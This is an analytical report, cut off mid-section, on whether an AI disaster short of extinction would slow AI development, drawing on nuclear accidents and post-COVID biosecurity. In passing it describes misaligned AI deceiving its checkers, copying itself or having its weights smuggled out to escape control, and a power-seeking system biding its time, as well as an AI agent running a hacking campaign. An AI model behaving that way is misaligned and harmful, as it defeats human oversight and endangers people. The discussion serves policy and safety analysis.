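# Would an AI disaster short of extinction slow AI development?

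## The claim and the terms it uses

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a "warning shot" is an early event, harmful or merely alarming, that might lead people to guard against something worse. Some people who fear that advanced AI will one day escape human control put a good deal of hope in such an event. They claim that before any AI system can permanently take control from humanity, a lesser disaster will occur, either because criminals or a hostile state use AI in a devastating attack or because an AI system fails somewhere important. They expect this to frighten the public and lead governments to halt or strictly regulate the development of more capable systems, making a permanent loss of control much less likely.

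The claim is appealing because governments seldom act on dangers that nobody has yet seen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A disaster would seem to resolve this dilemma. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as making his support for much stronger rules depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post by the pseudonymous writer lc (2022) on the forum LessWrong, makes a strong version of the claim, that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame a large technology company's AI laboratory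 for millions of deaths. Rob Bensinger replied under the post that its title was too confident and that a warning shot could just as plausibly bring advanced AI closer as delay it.

### Five links

The claim is a chain, and it breaks if any one of these links breaks:

1. A disaster happens early enough to leave time for a response.
2. The public and officials blame AI for it.
3. Governments or companies act.
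4. Their action slows the development of more capable models, and not only the release or use of existing ones.
5. The slowdown lowers the later risk of misalignment, that is, of AI systems pursuing aims that nobody intended.

The disaster may never come, or may come too late. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, rates those outcomes, along with a confused response, as more likely than a shock that makes the world take the danger seriously. One reason, given by Kokotajlo (2020) in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, is that an AI system that wants power has only a narrow range of ability in which it is strong enough to frighten people but weak enough to fail, and a system in that range would probably wait. One reply objected that the range is narrow only if the frightening event has to be something like the seizure of a country, since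 killing many people takes less ability. The argument covers only AI systems with aims of their own, so it gives no reason to expect a criminal with a capable model to wait.

People may not blame AI for a disaster it causes. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, imagined an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first explanation in the national news is a power cut, another hospital suspects a bad firmware update, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. Governments that do blame AI may respond by buying more of it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (LessWrong, 2026) describes greater use of AI for defence as the most likely result of an AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

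New rules could also fail to restrict the laboratories. A commenter on lc's post imagined a ban on selling graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) to the general public while the laboratories carried on as before. Another expected the most advanced projects to close and new ones to open abroad or in secret, a shift usually called displacement. That commenter thought humanity would gain time but have a smaller chance of getting safe AI.

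Even a real slowdown would only provide more time, which somebody would have to use well. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that recognising a problem is different from solving it, and that some remedies leave the underlying problem in place. For example, developers who penalise a model for lying may get a model that avoids only the lies the developers can detect.

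The claim needs every link to hold, so its probability is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links hold. Someone who gives each link 70 per cent, which is fairly generous, gets about 17 per cent for the whole claim. A disaster could also do some good without slowing development, which this figure doesn't count. One commenter on Elmore's post thinks accidents are useful mainly because engineers can investigate them and learn from them, as air-crash investigators do.

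*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight criteria, most of which divide the first three links more finely. The event must be likely, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It must provoke backlash, meaning hostility to further AI development rather than anger at an attacker or demand for defensive AI. A workable policy must be ready, with well-placed advocates. The fifth link has no criterion of its own because, under this framework, a warning shot succeeds only if it leads to effective action.

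### Kinds of harm

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. This report uses three of its categories, with slightly different names and definitions.

Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign that ran on its programming tool, Claude Code. An AI agent had carried out most of the operation without human direction.

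An accident is serious, unintended harm from an AI system, whether through a fault, poor containment or over-reliance. Shah and colleagues, who use the term "mistakes", give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance, and this causes a power cut.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A mild case would be a model that has learned to give answers its human checkers will accept, even when it has the information to tell that those answers are wrong. In a misalignment catastrophe, a misaligned system permanently escapes human control. Carlsmith mentions that control might become hard to recover if a system copies itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

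Real cases can mix these categories. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to smuggle it out of the company that built it. Shah and colleagues also judge severe harm from accidents to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. If they are right, an early AI disaster will probably have a human culprit, whom people can blame instead of the technology. Under the claim, a disaster of one kind, usually misuse, would also protect the world against a catastrophe of another kind. But checking customers and filtering dangerous requests, which are sensible responses to misuse, do little about a model that has the wrong aims.

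A sub-existential disaster does great harm but leaves humanity and its governments able to respond. COVID-19 was not an AI disaster, but it gives an idea of how large a sub-existential disaster can be. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the pandemic's toll at between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and every major government survived it.

A policy window is a short period after an event when a large change in policy becomes politically possible. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. The next year the United States passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased in double hulls for tankers. The proposal adopted during a policy window is often one that is already written and looks easy.

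### Two senses of "warning shot"

Some writers use "warning shot" for a disaster that has victims but falls short of the worst, while others use it for an alarm in which nobody gets hurt. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research group's survey of past technologies, notes this inconsistency and tries to separate the terms. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally final loss) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes, a wording taken from the EA Forum entry *Warning shot*. It defines a "warning sign" as any event that raises such concern, whether or not the event is a catastrophe. Its list includes both Chernobyl and Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, who harmed nobody. European opposition to genetically modified organisms rose sharply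 in the years around Dolly's appearance, but AI Impacts also connects that rise with mad cow disease, so her share in it is unclear.

The essayist Gwern, whom a commenter quotes under Elmore's post, insists that a warning shot is a harmless event, in which "nothing bad happened that time"; otherwise it would simply be a shot. Elmore's post criticises people who hope for small disasters. Carlsmith applies the term to misbehaviour that developers catch and correct in fairly weak systems, and he would rather see it early, when it is easier to control and there is more time to learn from it. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", which a later commenter thought a good description of the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo's definition doesn't mention harm, but requires the event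 to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI.

Here a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that raises concern about worse events of the same kind and *could* prompt action against them. We use "could" because if only events that reduced existential risk counted as warning shots, then warning shots would reduce existential risk by definition, and the question would go unanswered. Gwern similarly complains that people who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. The claim is mostly about warning shots that do real damage, for which "sub-existential disaster" is the more exact term.

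### The industry in late 2026

The restrictions a government could impose depend on who builds AI. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sell access to their models over the internet but keep private the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. They also withhold some models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have systems far more powerful than their public ones.

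The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from September in which closed models fill the top four places and open-weight models the next four. How far behind they are depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed by 93 days, while Amazon's Ergo trailed by 177. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months on the length of task that models can handle. The lag in hacking ability, which matters more to a misuse disaster, is 6-7 months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the strongest systems in existence.

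A developer can withdraw a closed model the day after a disaster, but nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them. Based on these figures, an open-weight model of similar ability would follow the withdrawn model within about half a year.

### The response ladder

Responses to a disaster differ greatly in how they affect AI development, and the word "regulation" is too broad to distinguish them. Suppose an extortion gang uses an AI agent to shut down water treatment in several cities, and hundreds of people die. The responses below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and all the examples are invented.

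| Rung | What might follow the attack on the water supply |
|---|---|
| 1. Inquiries | A legislature questions the developer's executives and appoints a commission to establish how the gang got the model to cooperate. |
| 2. Voluntary fixes | The developer trains its model to refuse work on water-plant control software, and its competitors do the same. |
| 3. Reporting duties | A new law obliges frontier developers to tell a regulator about any serious incident within three days. |
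| 4. Limits on release | No company may sell a model that scores above a set level on hacking tests until a public agency approves it. |
| 5. Limits on development | For two years, no company in the country may train a model with more computing power than the largest existing one used. |
| 6. International limits | The United States, China and other countries with large data centres adopt the same cap and admit each other's inspectors. |

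Governments need not take these steps in order, and they are not starting from nothing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts were voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law. A disaster's effect is therefore what it adds to rules that were already in place or on the way.

A development slowdown, in the strict sense, is a measurable fall in the pace at which developers train more capable models. Only the fifth and sixth rungs are meant to cause one, and even they can fail if the cap is higher than anything a company had planned to build. A limit on release still lets a developer train as fast as it likes and use the resulting models in-house. This is a realistic possibility, since the strongest models are already unreleased.

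Limits on release may still slow development indirectly, by reducing the money available for training. Training a frontier model is expensive, and developers pay for it partly from sales and partly with money from investors who expect more sales. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual rate of revenue above $65 billion. A long ban on selling new models would cut into such revenue and could leave less for the next training run. A short ban might instead speed up development, because developers could train models on chips that would otherwise serve customers.

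Some possible responses are not on the ladder because they push AI forward, such as a larger budget for military AI or a crash programme of automated cyber-defence. Disagreement about the claim is largely about which response to expect, and each camp cites a different precedent. Those who think a disaster would curtail AI point to nuclear power after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Those who think it would change little point to biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks, after COVID-19. Those who think it would expand security powers and speed up AI point to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

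## The case that a disaster would curtail AI, and nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, posted on 14 June 2022, lc argued that the right precedent for an AI disaster was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, rather than COVID-19. Nobody has conclusively shown that the accident killed anyone. Yet according to lc, anti-nuclear activists used it to win regulations so heavy that new American plants no longer made economic sense. The post was a reply to some people worried about AI who had concluded from the pandemic that governments learn nothing from disasters. COVID-19 had killed millions and governments were already neglecting the next pandemic, so these people presumed that governments wouldn't learn from an AI disaster either.

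### The argument from blame

In lc's view, a reactor meltdown gives the public a company and its industry to be angry with, whereas reporters covering a pandemic find only "boring institutional failures". The culprits in an AI disaster would be even easier to vilify, because the companies that lc thought likely to cause one, such as Google and Facebook, were already favourite targets of politicians and journalists.

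In the comments, lc gave the example of a large technology company selling an AI agent that is fairly good at war games but can't do original research. Customers install it in household devices, critical infrastructure and military equipment. A group of these agents then turns on people and kills large numbers of them in public, and everybody knows which company made the agents. lc expected the company to close its AI research at the very least, and Congress to create something like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines companies may sell. The strictest rules would resemble the obstacles facing a start-up that wants to build a fusion reactor.

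lc did not think such a disaster likely, because a misaligned system capable of it could probably kill everyone. So lc was defending the middle links of the chain (people blame AI, governments act, development slows) with little faith in the first. The example also makes blame unusually easy. If an extortion gang had been directing the agents, the public would have had a gang to hate as well as a company.

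One commenter argued that restricting an industry costs the government very little. Pandemic preparedness takes tax money, while a rule against new reactors only prevents future growth, which few voters miss. This argument holds up at least as well as lc's own, and lc conceded that the commenter's list of differences between the two cases, which also included the size of the anti-nuclear lobby, explained more than the original post did.

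The other argument was that the success of regulation depends on the hardware AI requires. Regulation would fail if anyone could build a dangerous AI system at home on a ten-year-old laptop, much as bans on strong encryption have failed. But it could be "surprisingly effective", as it has been against American reactors, if the work needs specialised hardware that only very large corporations can afford.

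Frontier AI development does now need hardware on that scale. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure. Inspectors can find building projects of that size. But this spending also weakens the argument about cost, because a government that stopped the largest training runs would strand a good part of the investment. Shareholders, lenders and construction firms would notice the loss at once. In June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, that loss was mostly hypothetical.

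Another commenter doubted that a government could define what it was banning. Inspectors can find uranium with a hand-held detector, but AI research looks like other programming, runs on chips with many ordinary uses, and can continue under a different name. This commenter expected a ban to break up the conspicuous laboratories but slow progress only briefly. The objection is strong against a general ban on AI research, but weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

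### Regulation without a disaster

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett also expected governments to act, but he didn't think they would need a disaster first. He complained that many stories about AI risk assume an "inattentive humanity". In one, by Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as fast as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would be more frightened by such an attack than by an oil spill that killed as many, because few people understand AI and it grows more powerful every year. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them fear a series of others.

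Barnett thought events had proved Schubert right. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held hearings, and thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause, all while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected rules to tighten as systems improved. He thought it 60 to 90 per cent likely that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

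If Barnett is right, a disaster would mostly bring forward rules that were coming anyway. He worried more about how good those rules would be. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to bypass the software locks on copyrighted works, even where the copying was lawful, and some people think this discouraged cryptography research around the world. A legislature in a panic could pass something worse. Part of Barnett's evidence is also weaker now, since President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Concern may be easy to reverse when there are no actual victims, which would be a reason to think a disaster does matter.

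At least one head of an AI company seems to think a disaster would curtail AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an Indian broadcaster in February 2026 that the head of one company had said to him in private that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. Russell did not name the person, and the remark is reported in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. It is second-hand, and it is a guess about politics by someone whose expertise presumably lies elsewhere. "Regulate" could also mean anything from a reporting duty to a ban. Still, the prediction came from someone whose own company would have to follow the rules, and who would have some influence over how strict they were.

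### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began early on 28 March 1979 when a pump failed. The steam generators of one of the station's two reactors could no longer remove heat, and the reactor shut down as designed (Claims Journal, 2019). But a valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, so the core overheated and part of it melted.

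The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, later estimated that the average dose to the 2 million people living around the plant was smaller than the dose from a chest X-ray. The accident still frightened many people. Officials contradicted one another, and about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

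President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported seven months after the accident. It criticised both the NRC and the plant's owner, and its report led to reforms in operator training, emergency planning and the design of control rooms, where confusing displays had contributed to the errors. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance, so that the managers of a bad plant have to explain themselves to their peers.

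On the response ladder, these count as inquiries, voluntary fixes and stricter rules for running a plant. Congress did not forbid new reactors. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, supplied more than 800,000 homes. It closed in 2019, 15 years before its licence was due to expire, and in 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it to supply electricity for Microsoft's data centres. If the accident did curtail nuclear power, it must have done so indirectly, by making plants slower and more expensive to build or by deterring the people who paid for them.

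### What had already gone wrong by 1979

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, combined their own database of American reactors with the NRC's records of cancellations and found that new orders had dried up before the accident. This timing is a problem for the popular story that the accident ended new orders. The table gives the study's main figures.

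| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor orders | Almost none by the late 1970s, and the last in 1978. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. | None for decades |
| Share of all cancellations | About 40 per cent | About 60 per cent |
| Growth in electricity demand | About 7 per cent a year from 1960 to the early 1970s | About 3 per cent a year until the early 1990s |
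| Spare generating capacity (usual target 15 to 20 per cent) | 27 per cent in 1974, 35 per cent in 1975 | Between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984 |

Koomey and Hultman count the slowdown in electricity demand growth among the most important causes. When demand grows by 7 per cent a year, it nearly doubles in ten years, and a utility needs many new power stations. At 3 per cent, it grows by only about a third. American utilities had planned for the faster rate, but after the oil shock of 1973 they got growth closer to the slower rate. Many kept building in the hope that the faster growth would return.

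Nuclear power had other problems too. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, which was ruinous for plants that were expensive to build and earned nothing until they ran. Builders had started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. A 1978 law opened electricity generation to independent companies, and investors began to carry risks that utilities had previously passed on to their customers. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, though they had no accident like Three Mile Island. In 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian published a book subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*.

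The accident therefore accounts for at most 60 per cent of the cancellations, and the true share must be smaller, because the spare capacity and the interest rates would have ended some of those projects anyway. Hultman and Koomey (2013), who returned to the subject after the Fukushima accident, accepted that concern about safety had turned the public against new reactors, but thought the industry already faced serious economic obstacles.

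The construction times do show a possible effect of the accident. For plants begun between 1966 and 1972, the quickest took about five years to build. The shortest construction time rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. A reactor begun in 1973 or 1974 would have been well advanced by 1979, when the rules changed, and harder to alter than one begun later. Koomey and Hultman call this pattern suggestive rather than conclusive.

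Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, because some of them multiplied the effects of others. Suppose new safety rules delay a plant by two years. The delay adds about 10 per cent to the utility's debt if it borrows at 5 per cent, but about 32 per cent if it borrows at 15 per cent. The same rules would have done much less damage in a decade of low interest rates.

The economic and political causes of the decline are also hard to separate. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build where environmental attitudes and policies were stronger. (Many leading environmentalists at the time preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a stopgap.) The association is only suggestive, but if local opposition was raising the cost of reactors, part of the "economic" decline was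 political. That would support lc's argument only a little, because the environmental movement was already active before the accident.

Three Mile Island may still have had a long-term effect. Reactor orders had already fallen almost to zero, so the accident could hardly reduce them further, but it may have helped keep them there. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) describes an American approval process that takes six or seven years, followed by construction during which the regulator may change its requirements. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and cost about $2 billion each. Regulation probably explains some of that difference, and the accident probably led to some of that regulation. Three Mile Island therefore seems to have hurt an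 industry that was already in trouble and made its recovery harder, which is a much smaller effect than lc claimed.

### Chernobyl and the treaties

Chernobyl was a far worse accident. On 26 April 1986, explosions destroyed a reactor in Soviet Ukraine, and the resulting fire released radioactive material for about nine days. Most of the fallout landed in Belarus, but some reached Scandinavia, the Alps and the hills of Wales. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. It admitted the accident to the world on 28 April, after Swedish monitors detected the radiation.

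Governments responded to Chernobyl unusually quickly. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, they adopted two international conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose fallout could cross its borders, and the other sets out how countries ask for help and provide it. Governments could move quickly because the fallout had crossed borders and the Soviet silence had exposed an obvious gap in the law. They could also negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the lawyers and engineers to draft a treaty and already included the Soviet Union as a member.

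These conventions are a poor example of a disaster leading to international control of a dangerous technology, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it can. Neither convention limited how many reactors a country could build or how they were designed. Although the conventions are international, they only impose reporting duties, which are three rungs below an international limit on the response ladder. A comparable AI treaty might require a government to warn others when a dangerous model had escaped from a laboratory or thieves had stolen its weights. That would be useful, but every company could go on training models as before. Such a treaty would also probably take longer than the five months these conventions took, because AI has no international agency with standing comparable to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

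### Who stopped building

Countries responded very differently. Italy best supports the claim that disasters curtail technologies. In November 1987 Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power: the siting of plants, payments to the places that hosted them, and the state electricity company's part in foreign projects. None was directly about closing the country's reactors, but large majorities voted against the industry on all three, and by 1990 Italy had shut its last reactor.

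France, Japan and South Korea kept building reactors. The world's nuclear capacity continued to rise after Chernobyl, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). The Soviet Union kept using the type of reactor that had exploded. Engineers studied and modified the others, and most returned to service, including the remaining three at Chernobyl, the last of which ran until December 2000. Russia was still operating several reactors of this type in 2025.

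Ukraine's anti-nuclear protests of 1989 were enormous, partly because they were also a way to protest against Soviet rule, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* explains. Parliament imposed a moratorium on new reactors in 1990 but lifted it in 1993, after independence, an economic collapse and an energy shortage. By 2016 nuclear power supplied more than half of Ukraine's electricity. Fear alone is probably not enough to sustain a restriction on something people badly need, since even the country where the accident happened returned to nuclear power so soon.

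Makarin and colleagues compared the growth in nuclear plants across many countries before and after Chernobyl. Growth fell immediately and never recovered, and democracies, which had most of the plants, accounted for the decline. An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies and finds a sharper slowdown in those with large fossil fuel reserves. This may help explain why growth slowed less in France and Japan, which had little fuel of their own.

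Makarin and colleagues think the best explanation is lobbying by nuclear power's competitors. In the United States, donations from fossil-fuel companies rose after Chernobyl, and members of Congress who received more of this money began to vote against nuclear power more often. There was no such link between donations and votes before the accident. Newspapers that carried a lot of fossil-fuel advertising began to print more anti-nuclear articles than other papers did. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, though they showed no special interest in other questions of public safety.

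The British evidence is more persuasive because the unions had an obvious interest and the comparison with other safety issues is a good check. In Congress, some of the money may have gone to members who had already changed their minds. The study still suggests that a disaster is more likely to curtail a technology if a well-organised group stands to gain.

The claim that Chernobyl caused the slowdown is less secure, at least for the United States. In *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a summary of the study on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok attributes the end of nuclear plant construction there to Chernobyl. Koomey and Hultman's figures suggest that the decline began earlier. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so the plants that opened in the 1980s all came from orders placed by that year. The number of American plants kept rising after Three Mile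 Island because builders were still working through this backlog, and completions picked up in the middle of the decade. Growth would have stopped once the backlog was gone, even without Chernobyl.

The contrast between democracies and autocracies also calls for caution, because most of the democracies with large nuclear industries were rich countries where electricity demand was no longer growing quickly. Makarin and colleagues include economic variables in their data, but with only one accident to study, it is hard to separate the effect of a political system from the effects of everything that goes with it. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as one of several reasons for the industry's troubles.

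### The cost of the fuels that replaced it

Countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal and gas. Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how nuclear plants affect air pollution, and applied the result to the plants that were never built. They concluded that the decline in reactor construction after Chernobyl had led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

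If each early death cost ten years of life, the estimate would mean about 32 million deaths. The draft warns readers not to take it literally, and the American part depends on the doubtful assumption that Chernobyl stopped American construction. But even a hundredth of the estimate would be about 320,000 deaths, far more than the up to 4,000 eventual radiation deaths that a United Nations forum in 2005 estimated among the most exposed people.

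The slowdown also made nuclear power less safe in one way. With fewer new reactors, utilities kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and incident reports show that such plants have more accidents. Makarin and colleagues could not put a value on the meltdowns that countries avoided by having fewer reactors, so they don't claim that the world was worse off overall. Still, the energy sources used in place of new reactors might have done more harm than the reactors would have, and an advocate of restricting AI has to ask what people would use instead.

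### What carries over to AI

The history of nuclear power shows that an accident with few or no deaths can frighten a country badly, and that a restricted technology can stay restricted for decades. Whether the same would happen with AI depends on how closely its circumstances resemble those of 1979 and 1986, and they differ in several ways.

Governments restricted civilian reactors but kept their nuclear weapons. In his televised address on Chernobyl in May 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev extended a pause in Soviet nuclear tests. The United States did not join it, and Soviet tests resumed the following February. Earlier, in 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In 1963, after growing public protest, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they moved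 their tests underground and went on designing new weapons. A commenter on lc's post concluded that a public outcry restrains the part of a technology that the public uses, but not the part that governments want for themselves.

Public outcry over an AI disaster could fall on the developers of frontier AI, because they are private companies that sell it to the public, as utilities sell electricity. Treaties have also limited nuclear arsenals, so military value doesn't make restraint impossible. But rival powers negotiated most of those treaties without an accident to prompt them. The same AI model can also write a customer's software and help an army plan an attack, so a government could forbid companies to release it and continue to develop it for its own use. In this respect, the nuclear precedent is stronger evidence that a disaster would limit the release of AI than that it would limit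 development.

Another difference is that electricity has substitutes. When a utility cancelled a reactor, it could burn coal or gas instead. It is not clear what would replace a more capable AI model, especially for a government that fears falling behind China. Ordinary users could keep using current models during a freeze on training more powerful ones, and this substitute would not have to bring a new harm, as coal brought smoke. The losses would fall on investors, on governments competing with each other, and on whoever would have benefited from the discoveries of later models. These losses are harder to see than a power cut, but investors and governments are well able to defend their interests.

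The anti-nuclear movement had been growing for years by 1979, and fossil-fuel companies had lobbied against reactors since the 1950s. Opponents could also use an existing licensing system, under which the NRC could order changes to a half-built plant without a new law. Campaigners for a pause in AI development are fewer than anti-nuclear campaigners were, and frontier developers don't need a comparable licence to train a model. But opposition to AI may be growing faster than opposition to nuclear power did. British miners were one group of workers with a reason to fear reactors, whereas AI threatens people in many occupations, some with strong unions or professional bodies. These people might use a disaster as the miners did, but they would want to protect their jobs, and rules on where employers may use AI could do that without restricting training.

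The nuclear industry lost public support partly because it had assured people that such an accident could not happen in the United States, according to Koomey and Hultman. AI companies have made no such promise. Russell told NDTV that pretty much all of their leading executives have admitted that the technology carries an enormous risk to humanity. An accident would therefore be less of a surprise, and might do less damage to their credibility. But it could also do more damage, because a company that had predicted a disaster, carried on, and then caused it would find it difficult to plead ignorance. lc's argument depends on the public looking for someone to blame, and these admissions would make the companies easier to blame.

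Nuclear power is a weaker precedent because AI advances faster than reactors could be built. The Kemeny Commission took seven months to report, which did no harm when a reactor took five years or more to build. By the time a similar commission had explained how an AI model caused a disaster, anyone might be able to download an open-weight model of about the same ability. To prevent this, a government would have to impose a temporary halt before it knew the cause, and Congress did not impose one on reactors in 1979.

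The condition of the industry may matter most. When Three Mile Island happened, American utilities had too many power stations, slow growth in demand and crippling interest rates, and many were glad to cancel a reactor. Frontier developers are in nearly the opposite position, with investors who are paying for vast expansion and would fight to protect it. But that could change. Kennedy compares the present enthusiasm with the dotcom boom of the 1990s, which ended in a crash. A disaster after a similar crash, with data centres half-empty and lenders already trying to withdraw, would resemble Three Mile Island much more closely than a disaster today. It would also be hard to tell how much of the slowdown the disaster had caused.

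## The case that a disaster would change little, and biosecurity after COVID-19

The people lc was answering thought governments had learned nothing from COVID-19 and would learn nothing from an AI disaster either. Later the same year, Nate Soares defended this view more carefully in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how people might lose control of advanced AI. He argued that governments had failed a fairly easy test in the pandemic and that AI would be a harder one.

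### Soares's argument

The test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research* explains. The danger is that an altered pathogen could escape from the laboratory and start a pandemic. In early 2021 Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, to work on this problem as a practice run for AI. His argument goes roughly like this:

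1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it was about as loud a warning about pandemics as anyone could expect.
2. Gain-of-function research should be easy to stop. Much of it depends on public money, and the only force behind it is "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful".
3. AI research will be much harder to stop, because enormous commercial interests favour pressing ahead and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
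4. People tried hard to improve policy on biological risks after the pandemic and achieved "approximately nothing". Governments went on funding the dangerous research and neglected useful work, such as building capacity to make vaccines.
5. A warning shot is therefore unlikely to make governments handle AI well.

The comparison between the second and third steps is the strongest part of the argument. If a government won't stop a few dozen grants after a pandemic, it is hard to see why it would stop one of the largest industries in the world. The first step is weaker, because although COVID-19 was certainly a warning about pandemics, it was a warning about laboratories only to people who believed a laboratory had caused it. The fourth step described the world in 2022, and parts of it are no longer true.

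Soares considered two replies. One was that AI might go well with very little help from governments, a view he said he didn't understand. The other was that the people giving good advice on pandemics were too young and obscure for officials to listen to, and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy with this, but thought that anyone relying on it had to explain why such people would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

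Bensinger made a related point in his comments on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. He did not think a warning shot could turn a civilisation that was failing badly at AI safety into one that managed it reasonably well. If one did make the difference, he expected that the civilisation would already have been very close to succeeding. The most useful warning shot he could imagine was a purely accidental disaster, caused by a narrow AI system 20 to 40 years before anyone could build human-level AI. It might delay human-level AI by about five years and let serious technical people discuss worse outcomes without embarrassment. He didn't expect anything like it, partly because he doubted there were 20 years left.

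Another commenter on the same post argued that even a strong reaction could fail to improve safety. Congress would award research money by its own criteria, and its rules might accidentally outlaw some of the more promising approaches to safety. Once there was a law, many researchers would also treat safety as just more paperwork.

Bensinger's claim is difficult to refute, because after any success someone can say that the civilisation must already have been close to succeeding. The claim is more useful as advice about what to examine before a disaster. Scientists had studied coronaviruses and messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines for years before 2020, so they had a vaccine in use within a year of the outbreak. The pandemic led to much less progress where nobody had done the earlier work.

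### What Congress paid for

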